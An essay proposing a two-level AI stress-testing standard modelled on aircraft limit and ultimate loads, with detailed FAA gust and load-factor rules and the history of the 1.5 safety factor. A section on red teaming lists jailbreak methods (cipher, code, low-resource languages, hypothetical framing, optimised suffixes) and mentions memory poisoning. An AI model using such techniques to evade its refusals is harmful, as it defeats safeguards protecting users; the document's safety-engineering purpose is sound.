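# Aircraft limit and ultimate loads as a model for stress-testing AI systems

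## The two-level strength rule and the argument for copying it

Aviation authorities judge the strength of an aircraft's structure at two levels, limit load and ultimate load. Limit load is the largest load expected in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. An airliner must carry limit load without harmful lasting damage and ultimate load without breaking.

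AI developers also stress-test their systems, by attacking them and by feeding them inputs unlike their training data. But developers have no agreed rule for how much harsher than real use those tests should be. This raises the question of whether a regulator could hold AI systems to a standard like the aircraft one, with one set of tests at the worst pressure a system is expected to meet in use and a second set at a stated multiple of that pressure.

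### What happens when a wing bends

A load is a force on a structure, such as the lift on a wing or the impact of a hard landing. Stress is the effect of that force inside the material, calculated as the force divided by the area that carries it. A pull of 200,000 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 tonnes) on a metal strip with a cross-section of 10 square centimetres produces a stress of 200 megapascals. Doubling the cross-section would halve the stress under the same load.

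When an aircraft flies into a gust, the air pushes the wing up while the weight of the fuselage holds its root down. The wing bends upward, stretching its lower skin and compressing its upper skin. When the gust passes, the wing springs back to its old shape. This is elastic deformation, and a single such bend does no harm. In a stronger gust, the metal yields, leaving the tip a little higher than before or the upper skin wrinkled. This is permanent deformation. In an even stronger gust, the structure fails because a part snaps or the upper skin buckles and collapses, and the wing can no longer carry its load. For most aircraft metals, the load that breaks a part is well above the load that first leaves it bent, so it makes sense to have a separate requirement for each.

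### The text of the rule

The US rules for large airliners are in part 25 of title 14 of the federal regulations. Section 25.301 defines limit loads as "the maximum loads to be expected in service" and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by prescribed factors of safety. This wording, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), still applies. The authorities have their own methods for calculating limit loads for each gust and manoeuvre.

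Section 25.303 sets the factor at 1.5 "unless otherwise specified", according to the current text in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. In a note to a recent rule, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, explained that designers usually express loads as limit loads and then multiply them by this factor (FAA, 2024). The factor applies to the external loads that the air and the ground place on the aeroplane, not to the stress inside it. Stress need not rise in proportion to external load, because a structure that bends a long way can shift load from one part to another.

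Section 25.302, which the FAA adopted in August 2024, makes an exception to the 1.5 factor when a system that affects the loads on an airliner's structure fails. The factor then depends on how probable the failure is. If a failure leaves the aeroplane with a factor below 1.25, the crew must receive an indication of it.

Under Section 25.305, the structure must show no "detrimental permanent deformation" at limit load. At any load up to limit load, deformation also may not interfere with safe operation. A control surface that jams while the wing is bent would violate this second condition even if everything sprang back afterwards. At ultimate load, the structure must hold for at least 3 seconds without failure. The 3-second requirement does not apply if the manufacturer proves strength with dynamic tests that simulate the actual loads. The manufacturer may also show compliance by calculation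 if it accounts for the effects of deformation or shows that they are insignificant. Section 25.307 allows structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and requires tests for other structures.

Suppose the limit load on a wing in some manoeuvre equals the weight of 200 tonnes. The wing must come back undamaged from any load up to 200 tonnes. Between 200 and 300 tonnes, it may crease so badly that it has to be scrapped, but it must not break. The strength rule sets no requirement above 300 tonnes. NASA engineering slides list some of the reasons for the extra 100 tonnes, including loads in service that exceed the design limit and parts that come out thinner than the stress analysis assumed.

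The airliner rule forbids only "detrimental" permanent deformation at limit load, so an airliner may keep a slight change of shape if it does not impair the structure. CAA's *CS 22.305 Strength and deformation*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule for gliders, has the same two levels and the same 3 seconds, but it forbids any permanent deformation at limit load and mentions the control system in particular. The American rules also vary by type of aircraft. The eCFR uses "detrimental permanent deformation" for small aeroplanes, as for airliners, but "detrimental or permanent deformation" for large helicopters, which on a plain reading excludes any lasting change. Authorities therefore agree on the two levels, and mostly on the 1.5, but disagree about how much lasting change to accept at limit load.

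### How developers test AI systems

Researchers call an AI system robust if it stays stable when given unexpected inputs. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two main lines of research on robustness, one on deliberate attacks and one on inputs outside the range of the system's training data.

Red teaming is the usual way to test an AI system against attack. People or programs try to make the system do something it should refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the red team mostly works through the text it sends, and text that gets past the model's refusals is called a jailbreak. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists some simple methods, such as rewriting the forbidden request in cipher, in computer code or in a language with little training data, or presenting it as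 a hypothetical scenario. Other attackers use an optimisation program to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. If 30 out of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 3 percent. That figure means little unless we know how hard the attackers tried, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) evaluates robustness in relation to the computing power an attacker uses.

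Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use, and it can happen without an attacker. A model that learned to read chest X-rays from one hospital may do worse at another hospital with a different make of scanner. Testers look for this by giving the model data from a new source, or by distorting ordinary inputs in steps (more blur, more noise, more typing errors) and recording how performance falls. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Real shifts also tend to happen together, such as a new scanner and a new group of patients in the same month. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*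 (2026), existing benchmarks built on real-world shifts capture only one kind of drift at a time.

AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can also face operational pressure from the task itself, such as a deadline that is too short or a safe method that is blocked. Operational pressure, attacks and distribution shift can together be called deployment pressure, which is the closest equivalent in an AI system to an aircraft's load.

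### An older idea: safety reserves

The idea of borrowing safety factors for machine learning is about ten years old. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) defined safety in terms of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk means that the odds of a harmful event are known, while epistemic uncertainty means that they are unknown for lack of knowledge that could in principle be obtained. The standard training method minimises a model's average error on a set of examples, and Varshney argued that this addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will be used on. They may also include almost nothing from rare regions, so the model's answers there depend on assumptions in its design. A low average error also gives little assurance to a hospital that uses the model on only a handful of patients.

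Varshney took four remedies from general engineering. A designer can remove the hazard altogether, as when an airship carries no hydrogen. A system can fail safely, like an electrical fuse, and a machine-learning model does something similar when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Procedural safeguards such as audits and training work from outside the system. The remaining remedy is a safety reserve, which can be a ratio or a difference. Varshney's "safety factor" is the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the load for which the designers built the system; the "safety margin" is the first load minus the second. (Engineers also use "safety margin" more loosely for any allowance between what they expect and what a system must withstand. The looser sense suits AI better, since it does not presuppose a ratio.)

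In machine learning, a reserve means training for the bad case. The developer does not know how much the data in use will differ from the training data, and so looks for a model whose expected harm stays close to the lowest achievable even under the worst difference. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) develops the same scheme for a wider range of uses, including surgical robots and self-driving cars. Borrowing from the four-fifths rule in work on discrimination, it also suggests that the risk of harm to a protected group could be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. This multiple compares harm between groups of people and does not set how hard a tester should push a system.

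### How close anyone has come

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published standard or detailed proposal for AI that sets two test levels with a numerical multiple between them. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2023) took aviation as a model and expressed the hope that shared lessons about failures would grow into "quantifiable performance standards" for commercial AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) found little work in the AI community that adapts the general techniques of system safety engineering, which underlie such standards. Developers' own commitments can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for promising that its models would "robustly" resist attack without defining the word in advance.

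Levy and Perl come nearest to the two-level rule. They also borrow from aviation, but from the certification of aircraft software and systems, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. They propose a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies. Then a statistical test estimates the system's actual failure rate. The test makes many small random changes to an input, records the model's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to those scores, after a mathematical correction if needed. It uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold. On small networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1 percent of it. But both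 stages concern the same range of inputs and the same permitted failure rate, so the certificate has no second requirement for more severe conditions. The test also treats failures as random and leaves out deliberate attacks.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from banking regulation, which makes banks hold more capital when their assets are riskier. Mehta would similarly have AI developers hold "safety buffers" of more testing, more audits and slower deployment. The proposal covers AI systems that developers run inside their own organisations. One measure used to set the buffers is a weighted count of red-team hours. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deeper access to the model, so a hundred hours by a fully independent tester who can only send queries from outside would count as twenty. Mehta calls these access weights illustrative. Another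 measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves under attack and distribution shift. The buffers grow with the measured risk, but they are not set at a fixed multiple of the pressure expected on a system, so they are a safety margin only in a loose sense.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* is the most useful source on test design. It calls for a benchmark that has graded levels of stress, varies at least two kinds of stress at once, and ends in a certificate regulators could use. It says the field still lacks such a benchmark.

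### The argument for a two-level standard

In rough outline, a two-level standard for AI would work like this. At the lower level, testers apply the worst pressure the system is expected to meet in deployment, and the system must do its job without harmful lasting changes. At the upper level, they apply a stated multiple of that pressure. The system may then do its job badly, refuse to continue or hand over to a person, but it must not fail unacceptably.

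A shop might use an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds, and expect a determined fraudster to make at most 200 attempts to get an undeserved refund. In the lower test, the agent faces 200 attempts and must refuse them all while still serving honest customers. In the upper test, it faces 300 attempts, 1.5 times as many, and may freeze the account and call a member of staff, but it still must not pay the fraudster.

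A developer would know the requirement in advance, and the standard would allow for the chance that the estimate of 200 was too low. It would also let a system degrade in a controlled way under extreme pressure, instead of requiring perfect service at every level. These benefits depend on six premises.

1. Testers can measure pressure on a scale where multiples mean something. Force has such a scale: 300 newtons is one and a half times 200 newtons. Temperature in degrees Celsius does not, and a day at 30 degrees is not one and a half times as hot as a day at 20. The difference is that a ratio scale has a true zero and equal units. The number of attempts in the refund example looks like a ratio scale, but the premise needs more than a number that can be multiplied. It needs the number to track how hard the system is under pressure.

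2. Developers or regulators can estimate the worst expected pressure before release. The upper level is a multiple of the lower one, so any error in the estimate carries through to both.

3. Assessors can tell tolerable failure from intolerable failure. For a wing the line runs between bending and breaking, with a further line between harmless and detrimental bending. An agent that turns away an honest customer and an agent that pays a thief have both failed, and the standard has to treat them differently. It also needs a counterpart to permanent deformation. One candidate is a false note that an attacker plants in an agent's memory and that still affects its decisions a week later.

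4. A pass at the upper level is evidence about what happens below it. If a wing holds 300 tonnes, engineers conclude that it would also have held 250 tonnes of the same kind of load. The AI standard relies on the same step from heavier pressure to lighter.

5. A fixed multiple buys enough safety at a bearable cost. With aircraft, much of the price of extra strength is weight. With AI systems it could be longer and more expensive testing, or a system so cautious that it refuses legitimate requests.

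6. Some body can set the levels and check the tests. Aviation has authorities that prescribe the load conditions and require manufacturers to prove compliance before an airliner enters service. An AI counterpart would need enough access and technical skill to repeat a developer's tests, and the power to act on a failed one.

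## How the limit load of an airliner is set

Limit load is defined as the largest load expected in service. In practice, manufacturers calculate it from conditions that the authority prescribes, such as pull-ups, gusts, hard landings and rough taxiways, rather than from a forecast. For each condition, they work out the load on every part of the aeroplane, and the highest load on each part becomes its limit load.

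Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, trace today's definitions to the 1930s, when the US Army Air Corps settled them because engineers were using terms like "design load" and "applied load" ambiguously. Their definition of limit load covers a structure's whole lifetime and the entire fleet. Even so, conditions can be worse than those the rules prescribe. For landings, the eCFR prescribes a descent of 10 feet (3 metres) per second at the design landing weight, and only 6 feet per second at the design take-off weight. A pilot could hit the runway faster, but the manufacturer does not have to count such a landing towards limit load.

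### The flight envelope

The basic quantity for flight loads is the load factor, which is the air's upward force on the aeroplane (at right angles to its long axis) divided by the aeroplane's weight. In steady level flight it is 1. In a pull-up at a load factor of 2, the passengers feel twice as heavy as normal.

Section 25.333 requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary of the flight envelope. Engineers draw this envelope as a closed shape on a graph of load factor against airspeed.

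The left edge of the envelope marks the most lift the wing can produce before it stalls, which grows roughly with the square of airspeed. Suppose an airliner with its flaps retracted stalls at 150 knots in level flight, where the load factor is 1. To reach a load factor of 2.5 in a pull-up without stalling first, it must fly at 150 × √2.5, or about 237 knots, at least. This is the lowest design manoeuvring speed the manufacturer may choose.

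The right edge is the design dive speed, which must be well above the design cruising speed. eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* offers two ways to set the gap. The simpler is to keep cruising speed at or below 80 percent of dive speed, so an airliner with a design cruising speed of 340 knots would need a dive speed of at least 425 knots. Otherwise, the manufacturer calculates how much speed the aeroplane would gain if it were upset and flew for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, before a gentle pull-up. The gap must cover that gain, and must also be enough for gusts, instrument errors and differences between individual aeroplanes.

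The top and bottom edges are the limit manoeuvring load factors. The bottom edge must be −1 or lower. At −1, the air pushes the aeroplane down with a force equal to its weight. Above cruising speed, this requirement shrinks linearly to zero at dive speed.

The load on each part depends on the point on the graph, but also on altitude, weight and where the fuel and cargo sit. The manufacturer has to check enough combinations to find the worst load for each part. The rules also prescribe how the pilot moves the controls. In one case, the pilot suddenly pulls the control all the way back at the design manoeuvring speed. In another, the pilot moves the control in a smooth wave, first one way and then the other, as far as the stops or the pilot's strength allow. The rules assume that a pilot applies at most 300 pounds of force to the rudder pedals.

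### The load factor formula and a worked example

Section 25.337 gives a formula for the top edge of the envelope. The limit load factor n must be at least

n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

where W is the design maximum take-off weight in pounds. The result has a floor of 2.5 and a ceiling of 3.8, so n may not be less than 2.5 and need not be more than 3.8. For an aeroplane of 20,000 pounds (about 9 tonnes), the formula gives 2.9. At 50,000 pounds (about 23 tonnes) it gives exactly 2.5, and every heavier aeroplane falls on the floor.

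For an airliner with a maximum take-off weight of 80 tonnes (about 176,000 pounds), the formula gives 2.1 + 24,000 / 186,000, or about 2.23, so the minimum of 2.5 applies. At limit load, the aeroplane must therefore carry an upward air force equal to the weight of 200 tonnes (2.5 × 80). Ultimate load is 1.5 times as much, or 300 tonnes, a load factor of 3.75.

Only part of that force passes through the joints between the wings and the fuselage, because the wings also hold up their own weight and the fuel inside them. Suppose the wings and their fuel weigh 30 tonnes and everything else weighs 50 tonnes. If we ignore the force on the tail and any lift from the fuselage, the two joints must carry 125 tonnes at a load factor of 2.5. Each joint therefore carries 62.5 tonnes at limit load and about 94 tonnes at ultimate load. To find the bending load on the wing, engineers also need to know how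 the lift, the fuel and the wing's own weight are spread along it.

The fuel rules show how far the regulator prescribes limit load. A manufacturer may assume that an aeroplane always carries a reserve of up to 45 minutes' fuel, and use that reserve as the lightest fuel load for the ordinary checks. It must then check the wing with no fuel, but only at a load factor of 2.25 and with gusts at 85 percent of their usual speed. The regulator accepts these milder conditions because the aeroplane should spend very little time in that state.

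### Gusts and turbulence

A vertical gust changes the angle at which the air meets the wing and so changes the lift. Engineers long estimated the extra load factor with a formula like this:

Δn = K × ρ × U × V × a × S / (2 × weight)

Here ρ is the density of air at sea level, U the speed of the gust, V the speed of the aeroplane, S the area of the wing, and a the rate at which lift grows with the angle at which the air meets the wing. K corrects for two effects, since the aeroplane starts to rise with the gust and the lift takes time to build up. For our 80-tonne airliner, assume a wing of 125 square metres, a speed of 150 metres per second, a gust of 13 metres per second, a = 5 and K = 0.8. The extra load factor is then about 0.76, for a total of 1.76. If the same aeroplane weighs only 50 tonnes and nothing else changes, the total rises to about 2.2. The lighter aeroplane needs less lift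 overall, but the gust jolts its engines and seats harder, which is one reason manufacturers have to check light loadings as well as heavy ones.

The present rule goes beyond this formula and requires the manufacturer to simulate how the whole aeroplane moves and flexes as it flies through a gust. eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads* sets the reference gust at 56 feet (17 metres) per second at sea level, falling to 44 feet per second at 15,000 feet and about 21 at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which are adjusted for the thinner air at altitude. They apply when the aeroplane is flying at up to its design cruising speed. At dive speed, the manufacturer uses gusts half as strong.

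The gust starts at zero, rises smoothly to a peak and falls back to zero. The distance to the peak, H, ranges from 30 to 350 feet, and the manufacturer has to try enough lengths in that range to find the worst for each load. A long wing may respond most strongly to one length and the tail to another. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the peak speed as

U_ds = U_ref × F_g × (H / 350)^(1/6)

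where U_ref is the reference gust speed. F_g depends on the aeroplane's weights and maximum operating altitude, and rises from its sea-level value to 1 at that altitude. With the same F_g, a gust that takes 30 feet to reach its peak is about two-thirds as strong as one that takes 350 feet.

The requirement covers continuous turbulence as well as single gusts, because real turbulence is a long run of irregular bumps that can set a structure swinging. The manufacturer calculates how much each load varies per unit of turbulence intensity and multiplies that ratio by a prescribed intensity. Adding the result to the load in steady flight gives one limit load, and subtracting it gives the other. If a part carries 10 tonnes in steady flight, and the load varies by 0.1 tonnes for each foot per second of turbulence, a prescribed intensity of 80 feet per second gives limit loads of 18 and 2 tonnes.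 The reference intensity is 90 feet per second at sea level and 79 from 24,000 feet upwards.

In 2014, the FAA removed the differences between the American and European gust rules with *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*. The new rule added no requirements beyond those manufacturers already had to meet for European approval.

### Where the gust figures came from

NACA, the American aeronautics agency that later became NASA, began measuring loads on aircraft in everyday service in 1933. In its first recorder, a stylus scratched a trace of speed against acceleration on smoked glass. Engineers could compare this directly with the designer's envelope, but the trace did not show when each acceleration occurred. In 1946 NACA introduced a recorder that wrote speed, acceleration and altitude on moving film. Staff read the film by hand, counting the peaks and attributing each one to a gust,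 a manoeuvre or a bump on the ground.

These instruments measured the aeroplane's response, so researchers had to calculate the gust by using a formula like the one above in reverse. This also let them use measurements from one type of aeroplane to predict the loads on another. The result depended on the correction factor K. Over the years, agencies adopted different versions of K and so arrived at different design gust speeds for much the same weather.

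After 1971, NASA used its film recorders only on private and other small aircraft. Later work on airliners used digital records, including data from Boeing 727s and 747s, DC-10s and L-1011s flown between 1978 and 1982. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also ran a large recording programme, and the FAA used its data to revise the gust statistics. This led to the present form of the single-gust rule, which the FAA proposed in *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994) and adopted in 1996.

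In a task for its advisory committee, the FAA (1994) noted that recent measurements suggested that gusts might be more severe than the old figures assumed at low altitude, where pilots fly with the flaps out. The single-gust figures have changed less. In 2014 the reference line stopped at 26 feet per second at 50,000 feet, and the present rule continues the same line to 60,000 feet.

An older American method for continuous turbulence, which the FAA withdrew in its 2014 rule, based limit load on how often turbulence would exceed it. The manufacturer modelled the flights that an aeroplane would make over its life and set limit load at the level that turbulence would exceed twice in 100,000 flight hours, or once in 50,000 hours. Larsen and Raju put the usual design life of an airliner at 75,000 flights over 30 years. If each flight lasted an hour, an aeroplane would exceed a given limit load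 1.5 times in its life, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so 1,500 times. Real flying may be gentler than the model. Still, on these figures limit load is closer to the worst load expected in the life of one aeroplane than to the worst in the life of a fleet, and some flights have exceeded it.

### Keeping flights inside the envelope

The manufacturer's calculation holds only if airlines fly the aeroplane roughly as the manufacturer assumed, so the rules tie the limits in the flight manual to the structural limits. The manufacturer must check every practicable distribution of fuel, passengers and cargo that the manual allows, and an airline may not load the aeroplane in any other way. Under eCFR's *§ 25.1507 Maneuvering speed*, the manoeuvring speed given to pilots may not exceed the design manoeuvring speed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1531 Maneuvering flight load factors* (2024),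 the load factors allowed in service may not exceed the top edge of the envelope.

Pilots can slow down before they reach rough air, and a slower aeroplane takes less load from the same gust. The rules define a design speed for the strongest gusts and normally require the design cruising speed to exceed it by at least 1.32 times the reference gust speed, a margin of about 44 knots at sea level. This margin allows for the speed an aeroplane may gain by accident in severe turbulence.

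Flight-control software can prevent pilots from exceeding a given load factor. On the Airbus A320, for example, the normal flight-control mode limits the load factor to 2.5 with the flaps retracted, however hard the pilot pulls back on the sidestick. Section 25.337 lets a manufacturer design for lower load factors than the formula gives if features of the aeroplane make it "impossible to exceed these values in flight", which an instruction in the manual cannot do.

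### When a protective system fails

Using software to limit the load creates a new problem, because the load may rise if the software fails. For years the FAA handled this case by case, as in *Airworthiness standards* (2007), its special conditions for the Boeing 737-900ER. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already added general criteria to its rules in *K25.1 General* (2005). The FAA followed with Section 25.302, the exception to the 1.5 factor, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Both rules cover systems such as autopilots, fuel management and load alleviation (which moves control surfaces to reduce the load from a gust).

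While the system works, the usual factor of 1.5 applies, and the manufacturer may include the system's effect when it calculates limit loads. But it must also check what happens somewhat beyond limit load. Suppose a system reduces the bending of a wing by raising the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the tips. Once the ailerons reach their stops, the system cannot reduce the bending any further, and from there the load rises faster as the gust gets stronger. Multiplying the limit load by 1.5 would not account for this change. The manufacturer may skip the check if it shows that the aeroplane cannot go beyond the limit conditions.

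If the system fails, the manufacturer has to make two calculations. The first covers the moment of failure. It starts from level flight, includes the pilot's attempt to correct the problem, and multiplies the resulting loads by a factor that depends on how probable the failure is. The second covers the rest of the flight, in which the aeroplane may still meet a limit gust or make a limit manoeuvre. This factor depends on the probability of being in the failed state, which is

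Q = T × P

where P is the probability of the failure per hour and T is the average time in hours that the aeroplane spends in the failed state.

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per hour. If the crew notices it and lands within an hour, Q is one in a million. If the failure stays hidden for 100 hours, Q is one in 10,000, so the aeroplane needs more strength. For more likely failures, both factors are 1.5. As the probability falls towards one in a billion, the first factor drops to 1.25 and the second to 1.0. If P is above one in 1,000 per hour, the second factor stays at 1.5 however short T is.

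The reason is that a disaster would take both a failure and a heavy load on the same flight. If the failure is very rare, the combination is rarer still, and a smaller margin of strength gives about the same protection. Regulators are therefore willing to vary the multiple when they have usable probabilities for the events it guards against.

The FAA and EASA use the same formulas for these factors, but their rules differ in other ways. EASA lets a manufacturer leave out any failure that it shows to be extremely improbable. The FAA does not allow this for a single failure, because it has long held that nobody can show a single failure to be that unlikely. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to examine any further load condition that a system was specifically installed or adjusted to reduce. EASA includes criteria for flutter, a self-feeding vibration of the structure, while the FAA deals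 with flutter in a separate section. If an airline sends out an aeroplane with a known fault, EASA also requires the chance of being in the failed state and then meeting limit load to be extremely small. The FAA left this requirement out because it could conflict with its other criteria for such flights.

### Why the calculation is possible

This way of setting limit load depends partly on how narrowly an airliner is used. A trained crew flies it between runways, within published speeds and weights. The manufacturer can list the conditions to check because the flight manual rules out most of the others. The manufacturer can also measure the loads from different events in the same physical unit. A gust and a pull-up both put a force on the wing root, so an engineer can compare the two forces in newtons and multiply either by 1.5.

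The long record of flights matters as much. According to Larsen and Raju, the loads on airliners are very well defined because many copies of each design fly for decades. The conditions a spacecraft will meet are much harder to describe, so engineers commonly multiply their first load estimates by at least 1.5 to allow for uncertainty, before applying any factor of safety. They reduce this multiplier as the design and models mature. Larsen and Raju call the practice "empirical, arbitrary" and say it undoubtedly adds mass that engineers may never be able to remove.

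Finally, the weather does not change in response to an aeroplane's design, so gust measurements from older aeroplanes still apply to a new one with a stronger wing. But someone attacking an AI system can study its defences and change methods, so a record of past attacks may be of little use in predicting the next one.

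## Ultimate load, the factor of 1.5 and tests to destruction

American engineers settled on the factor of 1.5 between limit load and ultimate load in the early 1930s, mostly because it fitted the way pilots were already flying. Nobody derived it from a theory of how structures fail.

### How the factor came to be 1.5

In September 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his own weight and was testing every piece. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) quotes the letter in its history of American practice, which relies mainly on the accounts of two engineers who took part, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority.

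In the 1920s, the rules set only one load factor, at which the structure must not fail. It was around 6 for a typical civil aeroplane, and there was no separate limit for the pilot. Engineers spoke of a factor of safety of 2, meaning that the highest load they thought probable in flight was about half the design load. This was an opinion based on a few measurements, and new measurements soon contradicted it. In 1924, the Army pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply at 162.5 miles per hour in a fighter with a design load factor of 8.5 and recorded 7.8, so the ratio of design load to measured load was only 1.09. The Army raised the design load factor for fighters to 12, but in tests reported in 1930 one of the stronger fighters reached 9, a ratio of 1.33.

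The figure of 1.5 entered the Air Corps requirements in 1930, at first only for the tail. Designers calculated the tail load that would balance the aeroplane at each angle of flight, adjusted it for speed, and added 50 percent. Flight tests of the time measured tail loads of about two-thirds of the design loads, but could not show whether 50 percent was the right amount to add. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while another used the same data with a factor of 1.5 and found them about right.

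Shanley favoured 1.5 because it let pilots fly harder. If a fighter breaks at a load factor of 12, a factor of safety of 2 lets the pilot pull up to 6, and a factor of 1.5 allows up to 8. The lower factor required no extra metal and imposed no penalty on existing aeroplanes. Pilots were already reaching two-thirds of the design load with no visible harm to the structure. Epstein later wrote that the factor began as an opinion of what was representative of flying in service. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, add that nobody could have substantiated it statistically at the time.

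The US Navy had a more complicated system. Its tails had to carry 1.5 times the largest balancing load without permanent deformation and 2.0 times that load without failure. For other parts, the breaking load had to exceed the load at which the part stopped being elastic by a factor of at least 1.5 for dives and 1.35 for everything else. The Air Corps preferred a single number, and adopted 1.5 for the whole structure in the March 1934 revision of its design handbook. The civil rules followed that year. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a single factor was mainly meant to standardise strength across types of aeroplane that had previously had their own load factors.

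The engineers of the 1930s also decided not to design for the highest recorded load. With a factor of 1.5, that would have meant an ultimate load factor of 15.75 for fighters, and the Air Corps thought the added strength did not justify the extra weight and lost performance. Both limit load and the factor applied to it were therefore compromises from the beginning.

### The aluminium story

Engineers often repeat another explanation, that 1.5 is the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength (the stress at which a material starts to deform permanently) in the aluminium alloy 24ST. If a part is made of a material with exactly this ratio and is just strong enough to survive ultimate load, it will also just avoid yielding at limit load. This explanation is attractive because it would give limit and ultimate loads a single physical basis.

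Zipay and colleagues test it against a 1940 table of aircraft materials, from which these figures come. Strengths are in pounds per square inch.

| Material | Breaking strength | Yield strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce, bending | 9,400 | 6,200 | 1.52 |
| Spruce, compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| X-4130 steel, thin | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
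| 17ST aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
| 24SRT clad aluminium sheet | 58,000 | 46,000 | 1.26 |

The ratios vary widely, so no single factor could have matched them all. For a 17ST part, the first level is harder to meet. If the part breaks exactly at ultimate load, its stress at limit load is 55,000 / 1.5, or about 36,700, which is above its yield strength of 32,000, so the designer has to make it thicker. For thin X-4130 steel, the stress at limit load would be about 63,300, well below the yield strength of 75,000, so the second level sets the thickness.

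The table alone does not disprove the story. Zipay and colleagues write that the other materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5, but their own table gives 1.53 for 1025 steel, widely used in the 1920s, and 1.52 for spruce in bending. The dates are better evidence. The Air Corps was already using 1.5 for tails before it used 24ST. When it chose the factor, the aluminium alloy in use was 17ST, which Muller and Schmid point out would have led to a factor of 1.7. Epstein, who was there, said that the ratio of 24ST supported the decision but did not cause it.

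Shanley also doubted the reasoning behind the story. A part in compression often fails by buckling, which depends little on the ratio of the two strengths. A part in tension usually fails at a joint, where it is less than 80 percent as strong as the plain metal.

### What the factor is meant to cover

According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor of 1.5 covers excess loads, deflections beyond those at limit load, and parts that are thin but within the manufacturing tolerance.

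Under the thickness allowance in the Space Shuttle's design rules, analysts used either the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum thickness, whichever was less, for strength-critical parts. For a sheet with an average thickness of 2.0 millimetres and a permitted minimum of 1.8, the analyst would assume 1.98 millimetres. A sheet of 1.8 millimetres would still pass inspection, though it would be about 9 percent thinner than the analysis assumed. In simple tension, its real factor of safety would be about 1.36 instead of 1.5.

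The factor is not meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, ordinary variation in materials, or manufacturing faults such as misdrilled holes and missing parts. Engineers allow for variation in materials separately, by testing many samples and choosing a design strength that nearly all of the material will exceed. For the "A-basis" value, they must be 95 percent confident that 99 percent of the material is stronger. The less strict "B-basis" value requires the same confidence for 90 percent of the material. Engineers apply the factor of 1.5 in addition to this allowance. Zipay and colleagues call it "serendipitous" if the factor also saves an aeroplane with a misdrilled hole.

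Earlier engineers gave the factor a wider purpose. In 1939, the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, considered lowering it because newer alloys had yield strengths closer to their breaking strengths. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor was tied to many uncertainties, including fatigue and "inaccuracies in stress analysis", and that it might help an aeroplane hit by shellfire.

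The two accounts conflict mainly over what an engineer may rely on. A wing whose designers underestimated the stress by 10 percent still has some reserve because of the factor of 1.5. But if every team plans to use that reserve to cover its own mistakes, the combined mistakes can exceed it, leaving nothing for a severe gust. The same could happen with AI systems if a developer relied on a single margin to cover a poor estimate of attackers' effort, a weak test and a faulty safeguard.

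### Other multiples, and their weight

Spacecraft engineers have tried to use a larger factor instead of testing. Early in the Shuttle programme, the US Air Force wanted to fly payloads that had already passed tests at ultimate load but needed modifications. NASA and the Air Force agreed to certify the modifications by analysis with a factor of 2.0. That factor was later often applied as a "de-facto rule" to structures that had never been tested at all. Other programmes used different values for untested structures, such as 2.6 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and 3.0 for the shroud that protected the Skylab space station during launch.

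Zipay and colleagues reject the practice of using a larger safety factor, such as 2.0, in place of tests. A factor of 2.0 offers no protection if the designers have misunderstood which parts carry the load, or if a brittle part shatters. Under the rules for Constellation, NASA's later programme to return to the Moon, no "analysis-only" factor could remove the need for tests.

The usual spacecraft factor of 1.4 also spread beyond its original use. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20, a planned spaceplane, on condition that the structure also had a factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 without the extra 1.1. They made up for the lower factor with measures such as updating the flight software on launch day to suit the measured winds and restricting how the Shuttle flew on its return. Each factor therefore came with other precautions, and a regulator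 who copied only the number would get less safety.

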